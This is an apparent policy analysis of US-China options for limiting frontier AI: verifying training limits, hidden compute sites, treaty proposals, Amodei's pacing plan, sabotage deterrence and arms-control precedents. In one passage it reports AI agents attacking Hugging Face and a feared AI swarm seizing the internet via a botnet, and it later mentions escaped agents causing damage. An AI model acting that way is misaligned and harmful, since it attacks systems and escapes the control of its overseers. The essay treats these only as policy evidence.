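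Baker and colleagues also consider network taps, devices that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Chips that securely logged their own activity would give the fullest record. But the American and Chinese governments would each have to believe that the other country's chips, including Huawei's, contained no backdoor.

People can find things that instruments miss. Resident inspectors could guard the meters and cameras, and short-notice visits could cover suspicious undeclared sites. Other states could treat a refused visit as a sign of guilt. Engineers could also report secret projects through a protected channel, which needs no new technology but works only if someone involved is willing to talk. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that large majorities in Congress might protect AI whistleblowers. An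 engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret state project would need far more protection than that, especially in China.

| Method | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | In use | Miss small sites |
| Sales records | In use | Often show who owns the chips but not where they are |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Feasible with today's few suppliers | Needs every factory to cooperate |
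| Inspections | Familiar from arms control | Expose secrets and need the host's consent |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Available now | Depend on someone talking or making a mistake |
| Network taps, power sensors and repeated jobs | Need more research and testing | Clever cheats may fool them |
| Records kept by chips | Some security features are on sale, but checking workloads is unsolved | Each side distrusts the other's chips |

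Baker and colleagues think that governments could, with little preparation, use the methods that rely on people, but that cheats could probably get around the technical ones until research makes substantial progress. They give no date for that progress in their summary. Designing, testing and installing the hardware would probably take years, though devices that fit existing chips could be ready sooner than a new generation of chips.

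An emergency might come before the technology to verify an agreement is ready. In Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI predicts that a deadly AI accident will drive Trump and Xi to seek a halt. He says no technology available today could confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

### Secret sites, cheaper training and stolen weights

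A training limit is only as effective as inspectors' ability to find sites large enough to break it. The table below shows how long sites of different sizes would take to complete training runs of three sizes, assuming the same chip speed as the earlier calculation for 750 H100s.

| Secret site | Power | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 8 years | 79 years |
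| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Satellites usually find sites with 10,000 chips or more if nobody is hiding them. A limit of 10²⁶ operations therefore looks fairly enforceable today, because smaller sites would take years to exceed it. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. They note that their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

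More efficient training makes the problem worse every year. At the eight-month halving rate used earlier, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take an eighth of that in two years. A 1,000-chip site, too small for satellites to recognise reliably, could then train it in about a year. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to cover the same abilities, and look for ever smaller sites. A developer could also divide a training run among several small sites. Chip tracking would help, because a secret site that can't get new chips has only the ones it had when the agreement began.

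A government that stole the weights of a rival's model could skip most of the training, so it could keep every promise about training and still have the dangerous system. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights from American companies. Any agreement on training limits would therefore have to include rules on securing weights, and it would do nothing about models whose weights are already public.

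### Would China let inspectors in?

Wilkinson and colleagues write that China "cannot accept" verification that gives third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes, but they give no source. It is plausible that China would refuse to give foreign inspectors unrestricted access to its laboratories. But it would be odd for Beijing to object to sharing weights in particular, since Chinese companies publish many of theirs. American companies publish far fewer of their best weights, so a rule that opened every company's weights to inspectors might disadvantage the United States more.

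The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI to the public. But the rules don't give outside evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory, and companies that share their files with the Chinese government haven't agreed to share them with the US government.

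Inspectors may not need the weights if something like the locked cluster works. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, discuss approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say that the methods vary in maturity and that any arrangement will need more testing and talks with governments and companies. The Chinese researchers can't make commitments for Beijing, but their participation suggests that the subject isn't taboo there.

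American developers may be just as reluctant. Chatham House notes that private companies have commercial reasons to resist verification when competition rewards secrecy and speed. At present neither country seems likely to let a rival's inspectors examine its unpublished models. Wilkinson and colleagues don't say whether Beijing would instead accept a sealed device that reported only whether a site had kept to a limit.

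### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, proposes one of the most demanding agreements. MIRI believes that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely result is catastrophe (*Summary*, 2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would restrict training and ban dangerous AI research. People could keep using today's safe applications.

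The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models with more than 10²³. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the first limit. Monitoring would begin at 10²² operations, or at clusters as powerful as 16 H100s. States would move their chips to monitored sites, switch off hardware whose use inspectors couldn't verify, and halt production at any factory they couldn't track. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a limit a thousand times higher.

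In 2026 Scher and colleagues judged that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, though advances in AI could weaken it and the political will doesn't exist. Koopmanschap and Barten's work gives some reason to doubt that the plan would be technically sufficient. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could break the limit of 10²⁴ operations in three days. It would need about six months to match even the speculative estimate of the computation used to train GPT-5, however, which would give spies and whistleblowers some time to expose it. A missed cluster of 16 chips would matter much less because it would need five years to reach the limit.

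How much cheating the plan can tolerate depends on whether MIRI is right about the danger. If a single secret project could end in catastrophe for everyone, even a small chance of missing one is alarming. But a government that agreed with MIRI would have little reason to cheat, because its own project would probably destroy it too if it succeeded. The government most likely to cheat is one that signs under pressure and privately thinks the danger is exaggerated.

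### A joint American–Chinese laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) reject disarmament. They argue that a country giving up advanced AI would also give up medicines and economic growth, whereas giving up missiles frees money for schools. They would rather the United States and China both have the best AI at the same time, which is possible because a model costs almost nothing to copy.

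If two states only promised to share their models, either could build a better model in secret and share a worse one. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two governments to back a single laboratory, perhaps by merging OpenAI with DeepSeek, and give it the best researchers and the largest stock of chips in the world. The laboratory would produce one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would also get roughly equal shares of the computing power for running models, because a model is of little use without the chips to run it.

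This plan works mainly by reducing what a country can gain by cheating. A secret national laboratory would have to beat the joint laboratory, which would have both countries' best people and more chips than anyone else. But the secret laboratory could start from the joint laboratory's latest model and add its own improvements, and Goldstein and Salib don't explain how either government could rule that out. Each government would still want to count the other's chips, partly to find secret projects and partly to check the equal split. A coalition supporter would also object that the plan gives Beijing what the chip controls are supposed to deny it.

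### What happened with biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that rivals may break such promises. It opened for signature in 1972 with no system of inspections. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by signing. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly built a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989.

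When the United States rejected the 2001 draft on inspections that Ryan describes, American officials argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Critics could raise both objections to AI verification today.

A secret frontier AI project is easier to detect than a secret biological weapons laboratory. Large training runs need thousands of scarce chips and megawatts of power, while a weapons laboratory can fit in an ordinary building and use the same equipment as a vaccine maker. But AI projects will become harder to detect as training gets cheaper, so an agreement on training limits would be easier to verify now than in ten years.

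The Soviet case also shows that a state can't judge a rival's temptation to cheat by its own. Moscow put a huge secret effort into biological weapons, which Washington had decided weren't worth keeping. An American government that thinks nobody would gain from breaking an AI agreement could make the same mistake about Beijing, and Beijing could just as easily make it about Washington.

### Whether a coalition escapes the problem

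Even a coalition that doesn't rely on Chinese promises has to track the chips that Chinese companies use. The American rule on overseas data centres applies at the computing power of about 750 H100s, far below the size that satellites can reliably find. Enforcement will therefore rely on data centres' own records of their customers, with help from informants and intelligence agencies.

Mistakes about a rival's chips can be dangerous even without a treaty. If allied governments believed they had 11 times as much compute as China when they had only three times as much, they might agree to a six-month pause that used up most of their lead.

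Without an agreement, the coalition also has no right to enter Chinese data centres or count chips at Chinese factories. But it can start monitoring China without Beijing's permission. Its members would also have to check one another. Japanese or French inspectors may get into an American laboratory more easily than Chinese inspectors would, but only if Washington agrees.

Baker and colleagues suggest that if better verification tools let sellers confirm how customers used their chips, Washington could replace some blanket export bans with limits on particular uses. American companies could then sell more chips, and buyers would have a new reason to accept monitoring.

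## Whether a coalition helps or hinders a wider agreement

The allies could combine the two approaches by building a lead first and then offering to sell China more chips in return for monitoring. Many supporters of a coalition have a similar sequence in mind and see the coalition as a step towards a wider agreement. Whether this works depends largely on how Beijing reacts to a widening gap. Chinese leaders might become more willing to accept limits, or they might decide that they have to catch up before it is too late.

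### Talking from strength

Anthropic argues that democracies need a lead to get "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead to gain time for managing the risks and to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. The extra time would help even if China never agreed to anything, but the leverage is useful only if China wants something the allies are willing to give.

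In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) built a plan around this idea. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous would greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

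Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so the evaluators could check whether the company kept its promises. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in order.

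The allied lead limits how far the second step can go. Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects could overtake them, as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. He also thinks stricter chip controls and better protection against theft could widen the lead over the next three to five years.

For the third step, Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. They range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, through joint testing for acute dangers and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, to a full pause. Kumari reports that Amodei would accept any of these agreements only if the two sides could verify it well or if breaking it would not give the cheat an overwhelming military advantage.

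That condition has a good precedent. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the others' tests from far away. They left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect. Amodei compares his speed limit to the SALT agreements, in which the superpowers capped their missiles, but the New Indian Express doubts that it could meet the condition. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

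The plan's dates also conflict. If a dangerous swarm could arrive within a year, a lead that takes three to five years to build will come too late to help with the first emergency. Amodei can reply that talks on the easier levels should start now, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he welcomed the new incident channel. But then at least the opening talks would have to go ahead with the lead the allies already have.

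Leverage is a bigger problem. In the second essay, Amodei wants Washington to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Controls that stay in place whatever China does may gain time, but they give Beijing no reason to agree to anything. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute makes a similar point in WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). She asks "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" if Washington wants help with safety but also withholds computing power.

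A wider agreement on accidents and terrorism could resemble the incident channel, which both sides want for their own protection. Limits on development would require Beijing to give up its chance to catch up, so the allies would have to offer something in return, and relaxing the controls is the most valuable thing they have to offer.

Early nuclear diplomacy offers little support for gaining the lead first and negotiating with rivals later. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control, and offered to give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. The first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, after Moscow had roughly caught up. Defenders of bargaining from strength cite 1987, when the two sides agreed to scrap their medium-range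 missiles four years after NATO started deploying new ones in Europe. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in between, so historians still argue about how much the deployment contributed to the agreement.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice as a game between a leader and a laggard. Unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a state in this model can consider a catastrophe worse than losing to its rival. The game has four possible situations, which are mutual restraint, a race, a stag hunt, and Subversion, in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake it.

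The New Indian Express argues that Amodei assumes he is in the fourth situation and tries to deal with it by cutting off the laggard's chips. It reads the model as showing that this situation ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that chips matter less. If so, the allies should put more effort into sharing evidence of danger with Beijing, which Amodei's first essay covers in a single sentence. But the capability gap also affects which situation the two sides are in, so chip controls could still matter if they made catching up look hopeless.

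### Pushing China towards its own chips

A lead might also undermine a later agreement in three ways. The most familiar is that a country cut off from something important has a reason to make its own. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, the Washington think tank where Fist and Khan work. Before the November rule on overseas data centres, the institute estimates, China was on course to rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power abroad by the end of 2027 and to get another 7% from smuggled chips. If the rule works, Chinese chipmakers will have many new customers.

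Investors seemed to think so. The day after Washington announced the rule, shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%, while those of the model developers Z.ai and MiniMax fell by more than 6%. These moves reflect only one day of trading, but they suggest that the rule could hurt Chinese AI now and help the Chinese chip industry later.

Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who said that American chips made a "huge" difference and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's efforts to make its own. If the executive is right, China will develop its chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips, and export controls do little to speed that up. Still, a government that already wants self-sufficiency may pursue it more urgently after losing a supplier.

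Chip shortages also encourage efficiency. Kumari cites a report in Fortune that Chinese laboratories have found ways to get more out of limited computing power. According to the measurement firm Larridin, some Chinese models can handle about three-quarters of the engineering tasks it tracks at around a fifth of the cost of American models. American models remain better at the hardest tasks. Cheaper methods would be worth finding even with plenty of chips, so export controls can't be the only reason for these gains.

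If China does become self-sufficient, an agreement will be harder to reach because the allies will no longer have chips to bargain with. It will also be harder to check because advanced processors will no longer come almost entirely from one Taiwanese company. A coalition that wants to use chips as leverage therefore has a reason to bargain soon, even if its lead would be larger in two years.

### The temptation to act early

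A state that is falling behind may do something reckless while it still can. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that historians and political scientists since Thucydides have treated shifts in power as a cause of war. They think AI could make such shifts unusually frightening. If a state could use AI to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to shoot down nearly all of its missiles, the enemy could no longer count on striking back. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, argues that simple countermeasures would defeat such efforts. But Rendall and colleagues point out that a state in a crisis might fire early even if its fear was unfounded.

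Governments would also find it hard to agree on who was ahead. The abilities of an AI system can't be counted as easily as missiles and aircraft, and each side might overestimate its own. Or one side might enter a confrontation unaware that hackers had already got into its systems.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't unilaterally stop developing AI, but warns that an overwhelming American lead might look to Beijing like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort if they thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence.

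Preventive war between great powers is rare, though. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States during the American nuclear monopoly. In the 1960s, both considered attacking China, a weaker power that was catching up. American officials discussed a strike on its nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials hinted at one in 1969, but neither strike went ahead. A weaker power in an AI race could act early without starting a war, for example by hacking a data centre or withholding minerals.

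Anthropic worries about the opposite danger, that a neck-and-neck race would be destabilizing. Both worries may be justified, because a close race tempts developers to skip tests and a fast-growing gap tempts the weaker government to gamble. A large, steady lead might be safer than either a close race or a growing gap. Anthropic also says that there is no point at which one side wins the contest for good. If Beijing believed that, it would have less reason to panic, but Trump keeps saying in public that whoever wins AI wins.

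### Promises from the side that is pulling ahead

If the American government promised China a fair share of AI's benefits in return for restraint now, Beijing would have to consider that in a few years the United States might be strong enough to break the promise without consequences. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, and Fearon argued in 1995 that it can lead to war even when both states understand the situation perfectly.

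In a hypothetical example, two states share benefits from AI worth 100 a year. Each currently gets 50, but one is pulling ahead and after two years will be able to limit the other to 20. The stronger state promises to keep sharing equally. The weaker state can trust the promise and wait, or it can act now, perhaps by sabotaging data centres. It would lose 150 by acting, but the two sides would stay level.

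| What happens | Weaker state's total over ten years |
|---|---|
| It waits, and the other keeps its promise | 500 |
| It waits, and the other cuts its share to 20 after two years | 260 |
| It acts now | 350 |

Waiting is better only if the weaker state thinks its rival is more than 37.5% likely to keep its promise. If the gap grew more slowly, so that the weaker state could still insist on 35 a year after the first two years, even a broken promise would leave it with 380. That is more than it would get by acting, so it would wait even if it did not trust its rival at all.

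The faster the lead grows, the more trust a deal requires, which is a problem for a strategy of widening the lead and then negotiating. Amodei wants the leader to slow down, which would make its promises easier to believe, but also to tighten chip controls at the same time, which would make them harder to believe.

The stronger side can reduce the problem by first handing over something it can't easily take back. Chips already installed in a Chinese data centre are worth more to Beijing than a promise of chips in 2029, and much more than a subscription to an American model. In June 2026 Washington cut off even its closest allies' access to two of Anthropic's models overnight, and Chinese officials are unlikely to expect better treatment. The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would address the same problem by giving both countries each new model at the same time.

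Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might one day help states make binding commitments, though they don't rely on this. Such AI would arrive too late for the first bargain, which the two sides would have to make before either had it.

### A threat in place of a promise

The sabotage threat that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum considered comes from a March 2025 paper by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that rivals won't trust each other and would rather sabotage one another's projects than be dominated. It calls the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claims the standoff already exists because data centres are vulnerable.

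The threat would escalate in stages. A state would begin by spying on a rival's project, then secretly degrade its training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on it, and bomb the data centres only if all that failed. Hendrycks and his colleagues want governments to make these stages clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a larger war. They also suggest building large data centres far from cities. Two other parts of the strategy resemble the coalition's plans. States would keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue governments, and the United States would make more of its own chips in case it lost access to Taiwan's.

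If states would sabotage a rival that came close to building an AI system they considered intolerable, a coalition couldn't simply extend its lead until China had to accept its terms. This might help negotiations, since a leader that can't win outright loses less by agreeing to limits. But the threat of sabotage depends on each side knowing how close the other is to building such a system. Under nuclear deterrence, a state responds to an attack, which is hard to miss. Here it would have to respond to a research project inside a building, based on what its spies could find out. It might act too late or attack a harmless project.

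Accidents would add to the confusion, because damage done by an escaped AI agent would look a lot like the sabotage in this strategy. The incident channel would then matter even more, but its warnings would be harder to believe.

### The November chip rule as a test

The United States issued its rule on overseas data centres on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. One would expect China to have cancelled the meeting or stopped talking about AI if restrictions prevent cooperation, or to have offered something new if pressure produces concessions.

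China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted with its new AI chip restrictions, but in the same statement called for consultation and cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion", as Global Times reported in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Xi still met Trump afterwards and again called for coordination on AI safety. Apart from Bessent's unconfirmed account of a promise on military decisions, there is no sign that China conceded anything on AI.

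Beijing had other reasons to keep the meeting friendly, including the trade truce, so its restraint is weak evidence of how it weighs chips against safety. It may also be waiting to respond. China agreed to suspend its restrictions on rare earth exports only until 10 January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*, and it could let that suspension lapse. The rule gives existing data centres 90 days, which run out in mid-February. If either deadline worsened the dispute over chips and the two governments still kept exchanging test methods, that would be better evidence that cooperation on AI safety can survive such a dispute.

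The rule has already affected trust. The Business Times describes a tacit understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept critical minerals flowing. Beijing says the rule broke the leaders' agreement. American officials had been complaining for weeks that China was sending fewer rare earth magnets than it had promised. Each government therefore thinks the other broke a recent bargain, and both bargains were easier to monitor than a limit on AI training would be.

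### Coalitions with an open door

A coalition would give China less reason to think its time to act was running out if China could join. In 2023 Robert Trager of Oxford University and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whole countries, roughly as existing bodies check national rules on aviation safety. To be certified, a government would have to enforce agreed standards on its own developers. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and could refuse to sell them chips. Any state that met the standards could join, whatever its political system.

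Rivals sometimes join clubs they didn't found. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering, and China became a member in 2007. Banks are wary of countries that ignore the task force's standards, which gives governments a practical reason to comply.

Some conditions for joining a coalition, such as testing models and securing their weights, require a government to change only its AI policy, while others require it to change its political system. Amodei's condition that members reject AI-powered repression would require political change that the Chinese Communist Party is unlikely to accept, so it effectively excludes China. A coalition that dropped the condition would have a better chance of including China but would do nothing for people in Xinjiang, and its members would have to decide whether China's membership or opposing repression mattered more.

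China would also need a reason to join. If it met every safety standard and still couldn't buy advanced chips, it would gain little. But by selling it those chips, the allies would be strengthening a military rival in exchange for safer AI. Selling chips in stages, with each delivery depending on the last inspection, would limit how much either side could lose at once.

Some Americans want to pursue both approaches at once. The Institute for Progress recommends extending the lead while using the dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify agreements. A report described in Axios' *First look* (2026) goes much further, proposing a deal among all major powers and a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would advance slowly together toward superintelligence over perhaps a decade. The preparations the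 Institute for Progress recommends would still be useful if that larger deal never came.

### Five precedents

Governments have tried both closed and inclusive groups before, mostly to control weapons.

| Arrangement | Who was inside | What drew others in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, from 1975 | Seven exporters at first, including the United States and the Soviet Union; 48 now | A say in the rules and recognition as a responsible supplier | Made it harder to build a bomb, though smugglers found gaps |
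| Non-Proliferation Treaty, from 1970 | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and many states without nuclear weapons; nearly every country now | Civilian nuclear technology, security and similar promises from neighbours | Nine nuclear states today, far fewer than many people feared |
| CoCom, 1949 to 1994 | The United States and its allies | Very little, since it existed to keep the Soviet bloc out | Delayed Soviet technology, with some serious leaks |
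| Montreal Protocol, from 1987 | Rich and poor countries, including both superpowers; every country now | Limits on trade with outsiders, a fund and extra time for poorer states | Ended nearly all production of the chemicals it covers |
| Nuclear cuts of 1991 | The United States and the Soviet Union | Each side's cuts encouraged the other's | Thousands of weapons withdrawn, without inspections |

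None of the five is a clear case of an alliance using a technical lead to bring its main rival into an agreement. In four, the rivals took part from the beginning or soon after.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters met in London and agreed on what they would sell and under what conditions. The Soviet Union and the United States were enemies, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. In 1977 Soviet officials told the Americans that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test, and both governments pressured South Africa to stop. The group's rules aren't legally binding, and Pakistan still bought the parts it needed piece by piece from European companies. China joined the group in 2004.

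The superpowers used the group to keep technology from third countries, whereas American chip controls are aimed at the other leading AI power. Washington and Beijing could still use the same approach for things that neither wants to spread, such as specialised biological AI tools or equipment for making synthetic DNA. Each would give up some sales but keep its position in the AI race.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also started with two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, which submitted identical drafts in 1967. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The treaty is not the only reason there were fewer, because the superpowers also protected their allies and threatened to withdraw that protection if they sought nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. Inspectors from the International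 Atomic Energy Agency check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, but before 1991 Iraq hid a weapons programme from them at undeclared sites. Governments then gave the inspectors wider powers.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure the material they are looking for. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and that figure hardly changes from year to year. AI has no comparably stable threshold, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to build a dangerous model.

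CoCom, the closest match for today's chip controls, was an informal arrangement in which the United States and its allies decided unanimously which technologies to keep from communist countries. Soviet computing fell well behind, though central planning probably did as much damage as the controls. Members also cheated for profit. In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet navy machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, with control equipment from a Norwegian firm.

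CoCom is good evidence against the claim that exclusion makes agreement impossible. The superpowers negotiated limits on missiles in 1972, 1987 and 1991 while it was in force. CoCom's members replaced it with a wider group that included Russia, the Wassenaar Arrangement, only after the Soviet Union collapsed. But CoCom withheld computers and machine tools, while the treaties limited missiles, so Moscow could accept the treaties even if it resented the export controls. With AI, Washington is withholding chips, which a training limit would also restrict, so it would be asking Beijing to accept a cap on something it already can't buy.

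The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for an open coalition. It phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members. Non-members could avoid the restrictions by proving that they followed the rules. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply. The threat of losing trade was not enough to bring in China and India, which joined only after richer members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to pay for the change.

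China's later record under the protocol is mixed but encouraging. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that someone was again producing a banned chemical, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards. AI differs in that air samples cannot reveal a secret training run. More importantly, industry could replace the banned chemicals with others that did the same job, whereas no safer product offers a government everything it hopes to gain from frontier AI.

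The American and Soviet nuclear cuts of 1991 were parallel action without a treaty. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range nuclear weapons from army units around the world and from its ships, and destroy many of them. He asked Moscow to respond, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. A failed coup in August had made both governments worry about who might get hold of Soviet warheads, and negotiating a treaty would have taken years. Acting this quickly meant that neither side could inspect the other's cuts, and American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all of its own.

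Bush and Gorbachev were also giving up weapons that had lost much of their use. Soviet forces were leaving Eastern Europe, and artillery shells with nuclear warheads had become more of a danger than an asset. Frontier AI, by contrast, is becoming more useful. Matching cuts would be easiest in uses of AI that both sides' armed forces already see as more dangerous than advantageous, such as letting an AI system launch a nuclear weapon by itself.
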